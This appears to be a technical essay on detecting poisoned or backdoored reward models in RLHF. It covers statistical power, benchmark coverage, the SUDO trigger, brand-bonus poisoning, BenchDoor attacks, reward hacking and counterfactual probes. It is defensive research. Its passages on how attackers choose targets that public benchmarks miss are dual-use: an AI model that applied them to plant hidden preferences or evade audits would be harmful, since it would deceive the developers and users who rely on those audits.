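Developers usually set the random choices in training with a number called the seed, which can determine the initial values of the reward model's scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds will usually have slightly different accuracies. Testing on more pairs can't remove that difference because it comes from the models themselves.

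In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models from the same small language model, using the same 99,926 preference pairs and the standard loss, and changed only the seed. The models scored 74.32%, 74.88% and 74.55% on 22,561 test pairs. The best and worst differed by 0.56 percentage points, more than the drop in the example. Three more models with the same main settings scored 74.33%, 74.74% and 74.90%.

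An older study with more runs, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. On two kinds of preference data, summaries and helpful replies, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.3 and 0.8 points. These figures may be somewhat high for comparing a clean model with a poisoned one. Those two would normally share a base model, whereas the study also varied the seed in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

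Eisenstein and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 16 responses. Two models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time, even though their accuracy was similar.

Benchmark scores also vary between training runs. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, which scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2. Another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9. Since the listed settings match within each pair, the gaps most likely come from the random seed.

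Variation between training runs can make a paired test misleading. For example, *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared two methods of training models to click in the right place on a screen, using the same test items for both. The first method did significantly better with one seed (p = 0.03), and the second did significantly better with another (p = 0.02). Each result was sound for the two models tested but was weak evidence about which method is better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that evaluations usually quote.

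To learn whether poisoning itself lowers average accuracy, researchers therefore need repeated runs with and without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies the usual power formula to seeds:

runs needed on each side = 2 × 2.80² × s² / drop²

Here s is the standard deviation across runs that differ only in seed. The guide warns against using the variation between test items or between successive checkpoints of one run instead, since these measure different things.

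For a drop of 0.46 points, the formula gives 7 clean and 7 poisoned runs if s is 0.3 points, and 48 of each if s is 0.8. These figures assume a test set large enough to make sampling error negligible. Because 7 runs of each give only an uncertain estimate of s, a careful researcher would use 8 or 9. Comparing one clean run with one poisoned run would have a power of 19% if s is 0.3 and 7% if s is 0.8, however many test pairs there were.

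A developer vetting a downloaded reward model can't repeat its training, so they have only one score to judge. Even if many clean runs had established the exact average to expect, a standard deviation of 0.3 points would leave them about a one-in-three chance of noticing the drop.

Training variation could easily hide the attack. In Rando and Tramèr's published results, the 7B model with 10% of its data poisoned scored a point higher on ordinary pairs than the unpoisoned one. If the trigger, SUDO, appeared in 1% of the pairs in a mixed test set, the poisoned model would still be ahead by about half a point. It would fall behind only once the trigger appeared in just over 2% of the pairs.

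The same limits apply to the claim that poisoning leaves clean accuracy intact. Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially when power is low. An equivalence test suits that claim better. Researchers choose a tolerance in advance and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside it. Lin and colleagues did this for reward models trained with softened preference labels, using a tolerance of one point in either direction. All fifteen of their main comparisons passed. In one, the interval ran from −0.66 to +0.49 points.

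A fall of 0.46 points would fit inside both that interval and the one-point tolerance. A model with the fault in the example could therefore pass a properly conducted equivalence test on a mixed test set, because its average accuracy would have barely changed.

### Would a larger benchmark solve the problem?

A larger test set reduces sampling error only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Ten times as many pairs, 22,000 for each model instead of 2,200, would raise the power in the example from 6% to about 20%.

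The share of target pairs, q, matters more. The drop is proportional to q, and the number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so halving q quadruples that number. The table uses the accuracies from the example and shows the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The last column assumes that the models disagree on 10% of pairs. Neither column accounts for variation between training runs.

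| Share of pairs with the target | Drop in overall accuracy | Pairs for each model, separate tests | Pairs if both models take the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 5,900 | 1,500 |
| 2% | 0.92 points | 36,000 | 9,300 |
| 1% | 0.46 points | 144,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.23 points | 573,000 | 148,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.046 points | 14.3 million | 3.7 million |

If targeted prompts make up 5% of an ordinary benchmark, comparing the average scores of a poisoned model and a clean one could reveal the attack, at least if both are scored on the same test and training variation is small. An attacker who targets a common kind of request therefore runs some risk of discovery. If the share is 0.1%, which is still two or three prompts in a benchmark the size of RewardBench, the comparison needs millions of pairs to detect the attack.

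The number of training runs needed grows in the same way. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, a researcher needs 7 clean and 7 poisoned models when q is 1%, and 27 of each when q is 0.5%. Adding test pairs does not reduce these numbers.

The table also assumes that q stays the same as the benchmark grows. Benchmark builders often expand into new subjects, and the additions may contain no target pairs. Suppose a benchmark has 22 target pairs among 2,200 and its builders add 19,800 pairs on other subjects. The attack still removes ten correct answers, but the typical chance variation in the total rises from 21 answers to 65, so the fault is harder to detect on the larger benchmark.

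Enlarging the benchmark helps when it adds more examples of the target, but the builders can't add these deliberately without knowing what the target is. If the benchmark contains none, q and the drop in average score are both zero, whatever the benchmark's size.

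## When the test set contains nothing the attacker chose

Sampling error stops mattering once the target is missing from the test set altogether. A poisoned reward model and its clean counterpart may then give the same answer on every test pair, and more pairs of the same kind will not separate them. The argument has four steps:

- A benchmark score depends only on how the reward model scores the test responses, and usually only on their order.
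- A clean and a poisoned reward model can put all of those responses in the same order.
- The two models then get the same benchmark score.
- Policy training uses other prompts and responses, and there the two models may differ.

Benchmark scores follow almost by definition from how the reward model ranks the test responses. The Ties category in RewardBench 2 also uses the gaps between the reward model's scores, but those gaps are also measured on the test responses.

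A simple construction shows that identical scores are possible. Take a clean reward model and add a bonus b to every response that mentions a certain brand. If no test response mentions the brand, no statistic computed on the test set can distinguish the two models. Their effect on a policy can still be very different. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the policy that ideal training would produce:

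π(y given x) ∝ π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the starting policy, r the reward model's score and λ the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The bonus b multiplies the odds of a brand mention by exp(b/λ). Suppose the starting policy mentions the brand in 1 of 1,000 responses, and training with the clean reward model would leave that rate unchanged. With b = 5, training with the poisoned reward model raises the rate to 13% if λ = 1 and to 96% if λ = 0.5.

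Real training may stop well short of this end point, because the policy learns only from responses it generates. Razin and colleagues analysed a simplified policy trained with a reward model that strongly favours one good response and ranks almost everything else wrongly. They proved an upper limit on the training time needed, and this limit is inversely proportional to the starting policy's probability of generating that response. A brand the policy already mentions occasionally is therefore a practical target. A trigger such as SUDO has no effect during training unless it appears in the policy's training prompts, so the attacker must also get it into those prompts.

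### Does the fault spread to nearby content?

The construction confines the fault to the target, but real training might not. If poisoning also damages judgements about related content, an ordinary test could detect the damage without containing the target.

Poisoning can have effects beyond its target. Without its safety filter, the length attack by Wang and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. In the brand experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, reward models poisoned to favour praise of a name also became about 4 points more tolerant of criticism of it.

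A fault tied to one phrase can affect many kinds of input that contain it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used movie-review-style examples to teach a language model that "James Bond" signals positive sentiment. The model then misjudged insults and obscene comments as harmless when they mentioned James Bond, although the poisoned examples concerned a different task. Rando and Tramèr tampered only with prompts about murder, but their trigger, SUDO, then worked on many kinds of harmful requests. These failures would not show up on a test set that lacked the trigger phrases.

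Some evidence suggests that poisoning also does more general damage. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, raising the share of poisoned training data reduced a language model's gains on untouched benchmarks in all three tasks. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task changed a language model's behaviour far outside that task. An attacker therefore can't assume that poisoning will affect only its target.

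A developer might not notice the drop in accuracy. Suppose related content makes up 5% of a benchmark and accuracy on it falls by 4 points, about the size of the change in the brand experiment. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.2 points, less than the usual difference between two training runs. For the overall score to fall by 2 points, accuracy on the related pairs would have to fall by 40. The published evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the construction does, namely that clean and poisoned models seldom rank every test pair alike, but their scores can be too close to tell apart.

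### The chance that a test misses the target entirely

Let p be the share of prompts that contain the target. If a benchmark's builders draw n prompts independently and at random, the chance that none contains the target is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the attacker's target appears in 1 of 10,000 prompts, the chance that a test of 2,000 prompts contains no target is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. The table gives the figures for other targets.

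| Share of prompts with the target | Chance that 2,000 prompts contain none | Chance that 20,000 prompts contain none | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | under 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 14% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 82% | 300,000 |

Finding one target prompt would reveal little, because clean reward models also get many pairs wrong. About fifteen target pairs, scored separately from the rest, would be enough to expose a fault as large as the one SUDO caused. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is a target, a random sample would need about 150,000 prompts to contain fifteen targets on average, and the auditor would still have to know which ones they were.

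A target this rare can still matter in use, because an assistant that answers a million prompts a day would encounter it about 100 times.

Benchmark builders select prompts rather than sampling randomly from what people ask. Malik and colleagues took most of their prompts from real conversations, but they sorted them by topic, checked their quality and cut about 3,000 candidates to 1,865. They preferred questions with a verifiable answer and tried to avoid safety cases on which users might reasonably disagree. The benchmark may therefore contain even fewer prompts about a political cause that an attacker wants to promote than ordinary traffic does.

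Targets in the response are harder to cover than the prompt counts suggest. A benchmark prompt about soft drinks tests for a bonus on one brand only if some of its responses mention the brand and others don't. For an arbitrary password-like trigger, p is effectively zero in any natural collection, so no realistic sample size will help.

### What the audit-distribution theorem proves

Lamparth and colleagues proved a broader limit on benchmarks while studying a different problem, in which a developer edits a reward model to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. The developer checks the edited model on an audit distribution (a fixed collection of prompts and responses, such as a benchmark) and then uses the edited model to train a policy. The edit might improve the policy, push it towards some other bias, or make its answers worse.

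In the proof, every response has three numerical features, which can stand for length, expressed confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The developer's edit removes length from the sum. In the audit data, the three features are uncorrelated.

The proof then pairs this reward model with four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their responses. Compared with training on the unedited reward model, ideal training on the edited one changes average confidence by −(correlation of length with confidence)/λ and average quality by −(correlation of length with quality)/λ. The table shows the results for λ = 1. The value 0.1 in the third row stands for any small positive number.

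| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect on confidence |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Worse answers, with a side effect on confidence |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Worse answers |

Editing the reward model to stop rewarding length improves a policy whose longer answers tend to be worse, but it removes a useful incentive when longer answers tend to be better.

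The audit data, the reward model and the edit are identical in all four cases, so any score computed from them is identical too. This holds even for a score that uses the true reward, which no real benchmark has. Lamparth and colleagues list RewardBench and the headline accuracy of RewardBench 2 among the measures this affects. They also prove that ranking scores can't detect a change in the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive constant leaves every ranking unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as dividing λ by that constant. The larger the constant, the further the policy can move from where it started.

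Researchers produced a similar failure in an experiment when they subtracted a length penalty from Skywork-Reward-V2's scores and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on the result. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the policy's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

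Poisoning changes the reward model, whereas the theorem keeps the reward model fixed and changes the starting policy. The theorem also does not model an attacker, so the brand-bonus construction is the more direct argument about poisoning. The theorem still gives reason to be careful about reusing evidence, because a reward model that worked well for one team's policy may harm another team's, even though its benchmark score is the same.

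Lamparth and colleagues also prove that adding responses from the trained policies to the evaluation is enough to tell the four outcomes apart, provided that the developer can measure true reward and tracks every irrelevant feature that might shift. A developer looking for ordinary biases can start with length, confidence and flattery, but an attacker may have chosen a feature that nobody thought to track.

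A developer can predict the trained policy without training it in one case, when the audit responses come from the starting policy. The developer can then weight each response by exp(r/λ) to estimate what ideal training would produce. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely writes. In the brand example, a sample of 500 starting responses has a 61% chance of containing no brand mention. The developer would then estimate that the trained policy never mentions the brand, when with λ = 0.5 it does so 96% of the time.

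Fluri and colleagues also proved in 2025, in a result that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, that low average error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret, the gap between the true reward a trained policy earns and the most it could have earned. In the brand example, the reward model is wrong by 5 points on 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses. Its average error is therefore only 0.005 points, but training then makes those rare responses common.

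### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Benchmarks mostly use responses from language models other than the policy being trained. To test how much this matters, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one policy, a version of the small open model Pythia-2.8B. Each reward model used a different mix of training pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. The researchers treated the scores of ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, as the truth.

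| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model that did best on other models' responses did worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher scores without giving better answers.

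Accuracy on the policy's own responses was also a poor predictor of the policy's true improvement. Its rank correlation with that improvement after one pass through the training prompts was 0.20, compared with −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. (A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.) The spread of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. One was an artificial model with perfect accuracy and tightly bunched scores, which lowered the correlations for accuracy.

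An older study found less benefit from using the policy's own responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of randomly flipped labels. Each model was used in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy on RewardBench data and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Substitutes with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

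Wen and colleagues then replaced the test responses with ones from the model they were optimizing. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose slightly, to 0.65, for PPO. The difference from the Pythia results may come from how the two teams made their reward models imperfect. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which lowers accuracy everywhere, so one set of test responses shows the damage about as well as another. Razin and colleagues changed which responses the reward models learned from, so accuracy rose on some responses and fell on others. Targeted poisoning is closer to the second case, so the correlation there is probably lower than the moderate ones Wen and colleagues found.

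Newer reward models can also score about the same and have very different effects. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two unpoisoned generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. In pairwise tests on RewardBench 2 data, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%. They were also within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. Another AI model judged that RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct RewardBench 2 choices, against 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

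A benchmark's coverage can matter more than how many models it ranks. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on CARE, the researchers' own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. The researchers could build the more useful test because they knew which quality they wanted to measure.

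Testing the reward model on the policy's own responses likewise helps detect poisoning only if those responses include the target. A developer who samples responses to ordinary prompts will not see how the reward model handles a secret trigger, and may see too few mentions of a favoured brand to notice that the model gives them extra reward.

### Test sets that attackers can read

The 82% figure assumes that the attacker picks a target without looking at the test. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are public, so an attacker can search them and choose a word or topic that never appears, which raises the chance that the test misses the target to 100%. An attacker who publishes a finished reward model can also run the benchmark first and release only a version that scores well.

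*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes poisoned datasets designed to raise a benchmark score. The experiments used language models, not reward models. They covered three tasks, two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and five ways for poisoned data to reach training, with only one run for each of the 30 combinations. In every run, the benchmark score rose and the hidden behaviour appeared in at least 82% of held-out tests.

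In the most relevant scenario, the attacker poisons only the training data and leaves the benchmark untouched. In one task, models classified the sentiment of social media posts, and the attacker wanted posts about AI classified as negative. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training examples. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 56.5% to 73.8%, and the model labelled 99.7% of held-out positive or neutral texts about AI as negative.

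The improvement came from the other 90% of the examples, which were genuine and useful, not from the poison. It was measured against the model before any training on the task. In the untouched-benchmark scenario, gains shrank as the share of poison grew. A developer who sees a 17-point improvement has no clean version of the dataset to compare with, so they can't tell that the poison made the gain smaller.

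In a smaller experiment that comes closer to reward models, the researchers poisoned 10% of a set of preference pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. The score on an untouched helpfulness test rose by 1.0 point for Pythia-2.8B and 18.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. But Pythia expressed the negative view of AI in only 30% of held-out tests and Qwen in only 7%, up from 1% each.

Both models had nonetheless learned the attacker's preference on the training data. After training, they gave the attacker's response a higher probability than its rival in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%. A reward model scores responses rather than writing them, so the weak effect on the policies' writing may not mean that the effect on a reward model would be weak. However, the experiment didn't test whether the preference carried over to new pairs.

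Keeping a test set secret would stop attackers from checking their target against it. But a poisoned dataset could still improve the score, because the untouched-benchmark attack doesn't require anyone to see the test questions. A secret test could also still miss the targeted prompts. If they make up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 2,000 would contain none of them 82% of the time.

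## Testing with pairs of responses that differ in one respect

A developer who suspects a particular target can write test pairs that contain it instead of relying on a benchmark to include it. In the most useful pairs, the two responses are as alike as possible except for the suspected feature, so that feature is the most likely cause of any difference in their scores. Researchers call these counterfactual response pairs because each response shows what the other would have been if that feature had been different.

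### Building a pair

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favours Coca-Cola. The test has five steps:

1. Take an ordinary prompt and response. A user asks what to pack for a picnic, and the response ends by suggesting a few cans of cola.
2. Change one feature. Here, "cola" becomes "Coca-Cola".
3. Check that the length, accuracy, tone and formatting still match.
4. Score both versions with the same prompt and subtract one score from the other.
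5. Repeat with many prompts, since any single pair may be odd.

To test for a preference about tone, the developer writes one version that praises the drink and another that criticises it.

A trigger in the prompt needs a different design. The developer keeps two responses, A and B, and adds the candidate word t to the prompt x. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the quantity to measure is the change in the margin:

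change = [r(x + t, A) − r(x + t, B)] − [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]

A meaningless word should barely change a clean model's margin. Rando and Tramèr tested SUDO this way, but they counted correct rankings instead of measuring margins.

The simplest summary of a set of response pairs is the skew rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. Like accuracy, it ignores the size of the score gap, so the average gap is also worth reporting. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report both in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a policy whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI", and a reward model trained on rankings of those responses learned to reward the word itself. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, the version with "AI" scored higher 76.9% of the time. The average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula,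 this gap of 0.61 corresponds to a predicted preference of 65%.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to change one attribute of existing responses and nothing else. The language model may still correct spelling, tidy the formatting or alter the tone, and the score gap between the two responses then reflects those changes too.

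Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. If the original response has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original's score:

estimated effect = r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite)

If the original lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it, the second removes it, and the order of subtraction is reversed. The language model produced both rewrites, so the changes it habitually makes should appear in both and cancel out.

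One test of the method used a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. Typos were added only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

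The same thing happened across the whole dataset. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, as did the simple difference in average scores between the two groups of reviews. The estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method is provably unbiased under two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without changing it. The first assumption fails if adding praise makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter. A reward model that gives longer responses higher scores will then appear to reward praise.

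Double rewriting removes the average effect of being rewritten, but a model's output can also change unpredictably whenever the wording does. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity in a language model answering medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of 919 cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the changes in answers after the gender swap may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than bias.

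They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When they applied this standard to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests for effects of gender or writing style remained significant. With the same standard, they still found clear gender bias in a model that guessed people's occupations from biographies. They tested language models' answers, not reward-model scores, but the same control is easy to add. If a paraphrase changes the margin as much as a brand name does, the brand name is not a convincing explanation for the change.

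Yang and colleagues also found that measures based on probabilities detect effects far better than counts of changed answers. Such counts miss a fall in confidence from 95% to 85%, for example, because the answer stays the same. This is a reason to record a reward model's margins as well as its skew rate.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) to study five ordinary biases, toward length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions for each feature, rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite it again to remove the feature. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice served as the human preference.

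On average, the reward models favoured the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models favoured structured responses in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked them about as much. (The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a printing error, but it makes the structure result a little less certain.)

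A skew rate is therefore hard to interpret without the human rate for comparison. The reward models preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs, which matched human preferences. They preferred jargon in just under half of pairs (47.5%), but that was more than twice the human rate.

Reward models can also match people's skew rate while disagreeing with them about individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently. It averaged 39.4% across models and features. For flattery, the reward models' skew rate was similar to people's, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. People chose the flattering response about half the time, so a reward model choosing at random would have disagreed on about 50%.

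The researchers then tried to remove the biases by adding the unwanted feature to rejected responses from the original training data and training the reward models to keep scoring the preferred responses higher. The skew rate fell by 25.8 percentage points for jargon and 29.8 for vagueness. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (12.5 to 39.1 points for jargon and 16.5 to 43.2 for vagueness) because there were only 100 pairs per feature. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

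This repair works much like a poisoning attack with a benign purpose. The vagueness version used 1,000 constructed pairs, changed one preference by about 30 points and left the benchmark score almost the same. This is direct evidence that RewardBench can miss a large change in what a reward model prefers, though it doesn't show that a malicious change would go equally unnoticed.

### Measuring the change from a reference model

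The most direct standard of comparison for a suspected attack is a reference model, a reward model believed to be clean. The developer scores the same pairs with both models and subtracts one skew rate from the other. For ordinary biases, human judgments can serve as the standard instead.

In the brand experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the poisoned models favoured the doctored reply about equally often on both datasets. The increase over the clean model was about 66 points on HH-RLHF but only 25 on SHP, because the clean model already favoured that reply more often on SHP.

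Each change is an average over twelve targets, six names in two tones. The published standard deviations across targets on HH-RLHF are 10.4 points for the clean model and 9.5 for the poisoned ones. If these vary independently, the standard deviation of the change is √(10.4² + 9.5²), or 14.1 points. Dividing by √12 gives a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% interval of roughly 66 ± 9. The same calculation for SHP gives 25 ± 5. Both changes are far too large to be chance differences between targets. The intervals don't account for variation in training the clean model, which all twelve comparisons on each dataset share. If that model's training run was unusual, every comparison is off in the same direction.

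Part of the contrast between the datasets is a ceiling effect. With the clean model, the doctored reply already won 64.7% of SHP pairs, so poisoning could raise that share by at most about 35 points. The contrast is still large when measured in odds, which have no such ceiling. Poisoning multiplied the odds that the doctored reply would win by about 25 on HH-RLHF and by about 5 on SHP.

The choice of response pair explains much of the rest, since the two SHP replies had different authors and differed in much more than the brand. The researchers also used one language model to write pairs of doctored replies, one in the attacker's chosen tone and the other in the opposite tone. The table shows how often the attacker's preferred reply scored higher.

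| Reply the attacker wanted, compared with | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferred reply | HH-RLHF | 22.2% | 87.8% | +65.6 points |
| Original preferred reply | SHP | 64.7% | 89.8% | +25.1 points |
| Same name, opposite tone | HH-RLHF | 49.7% | 91.9% | +42.2 points |
| Same name, opposite tone | SHP | 49.3% | 91.7% | +42.4 points |

With better-matched pairs, the two attacks look equally strong. The clean model's share is close to 50% in those rows because each pair counts twice, once with praise as the attacker's aim and once with criticism.

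A reference model doesn't remove every difference between the responses. On HH-RLHF, the doctored reply was longer than the original in about 77% of pairs, but the poisoned models are unlikely to have learned to favour length instead of the brand. The critical replies were longer than the originals about as often, yet the models poisoned to favour praise scored the originals higher in 82% of those pairs.

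Effects this large can be detected with few pairs. By the power formula used earlier for accuracy, 40 pairs per model would be enough for the 25-point change on SHP, and fewer than ten for the 66-point change on HH-RLHF. Detecting a 10-point change, from 50% to 60%, would take nearly 400 pairs per model.

When no clean reward model is available, the labeller can sometimes serve as the reference. In the study by Hahm and colleagues, GPT-4.1 produced the rankings used to train the reward model. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 similar pairs, in which one response contained the word "AI" and the other didn't, it preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. The reward model had therefore acquired a preference that its labeller didn't share, even though no pairs had been mislabelled.

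### Editing in both directions

In the tests described so far, the developer chooses the feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, called the explainer, to propose features. The explainer reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests reasons why one scored higher, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

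Each reason must then pass two tests. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. For example, two responses answered a question about why cattle can fly. Adding the opening "No—cattle cannot fly" to the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Rewriting the stronger response so that it no longer began with a direct answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Reasons that pass both tests become preferred examples for training the explainer, and the rest become rejected examples.

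Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour gives some protection against rewriting errors. If the editing model improves every text it edits, additions will tend to pass but removals will tend to fail. This doesn't protect against length bias, because adding a behaviour often lengthens a response and removing it often shortens one. A reward model that scores longer responses higher could therefore make many reasons look correct.

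The researchers tested three reward models with three reasons for each of 300 new response pairs. On FsfairX, one of these models, 48.4% of the best explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without special training and 21.1% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. Across the three models, the trained explainers' pass rates ranged from 38.0% to 48.4%.

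More than half of the proposed reasons therefore failed, even after training. Passing is also fairly weak evidence, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests. A developer should look for the same reason to pass on many pairs, with larger changes in score than a paraphrase would produce.

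He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for faults. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they kept the reasons that passed both tests where the model's preference differed from people's. Grouping and filtering these reasons left six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. Training the reward model against these preferences raised its score on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2 to 78.7. Training it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so the targeted examples added only about 2.5 points.

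These were all ordinary biases, and the researchers did not test a poisoned model. Padding and polished wording occur in almost any sample of responses, so 50 pairs can be enough to reveal them. But the explainer can propose a brand as a reason only if that brand appears in the responses it is given.

### Conditions for a valid probe

A probe, meaning a set of response pairs built to test one suspicion, must vary the feature the attacker chose. Pairs that differ only in tone can miss an attack that rewards any mention of a name. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained some reward models on HH-RLHF without examples of the opposite tone. These models scored the doctored reply above the original in 99.6% of pairs, but scored the attacker's tone above the opposite one in only 61.5%, about 12 points more than the clean model. A developer who suspects that an attack targets a brand should test pairs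 that differ in whether they mention the brand, and pairs that differ in how they describe it.

A test pair can help reveal poisoning even if it names something similar to the target instead of the target itself. The same researchers replaced each name in the doctored replies with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or BP for Shell. The poisoned HH-RLHF models still scored the doctored reply above the original in 63.8% of pairs. There is no matching figure for the clean model, but if it scored replies with the new names like those with the old ones, the poisoned models' rate was about 42 percentage points higher. Under the same assumption, the gap on SHP was only 11 points. The effect on similar names also varied widely between targets. On HH-RLHF, replies praising Coca-Cola scored above the originals 97.0% of the time, and those praising Pepsi did so 86.4% of the time. For critical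 replies, the rate fell from 91.9% with Planned Parenthood to 39.0% with "family planning clinics".

The edited text also needs to read naturally. One doctored reply about preventing wrinkles ended by praising Coca-Cola for "preventing serious thirst for over 130 years". A sound reward model should score this lower, and the penalty can hide an implanted bonus. If the awkward sentence lowers the score by 2 points and the bonus adds 1.5, the original still scores higher and the skew rate doesn't change. The bonus shifts the average margin by 1.5 points, but only a comparison with a reference model would show it. Since reward models use different scales, Reber and colleagues express such effects in standard deviations before comparing models.

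Some features can't be varied naturally in every response. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the second rewrite included the question of whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They recommend reading the rewrites and dropping datasets in which the feature often makes no sense.

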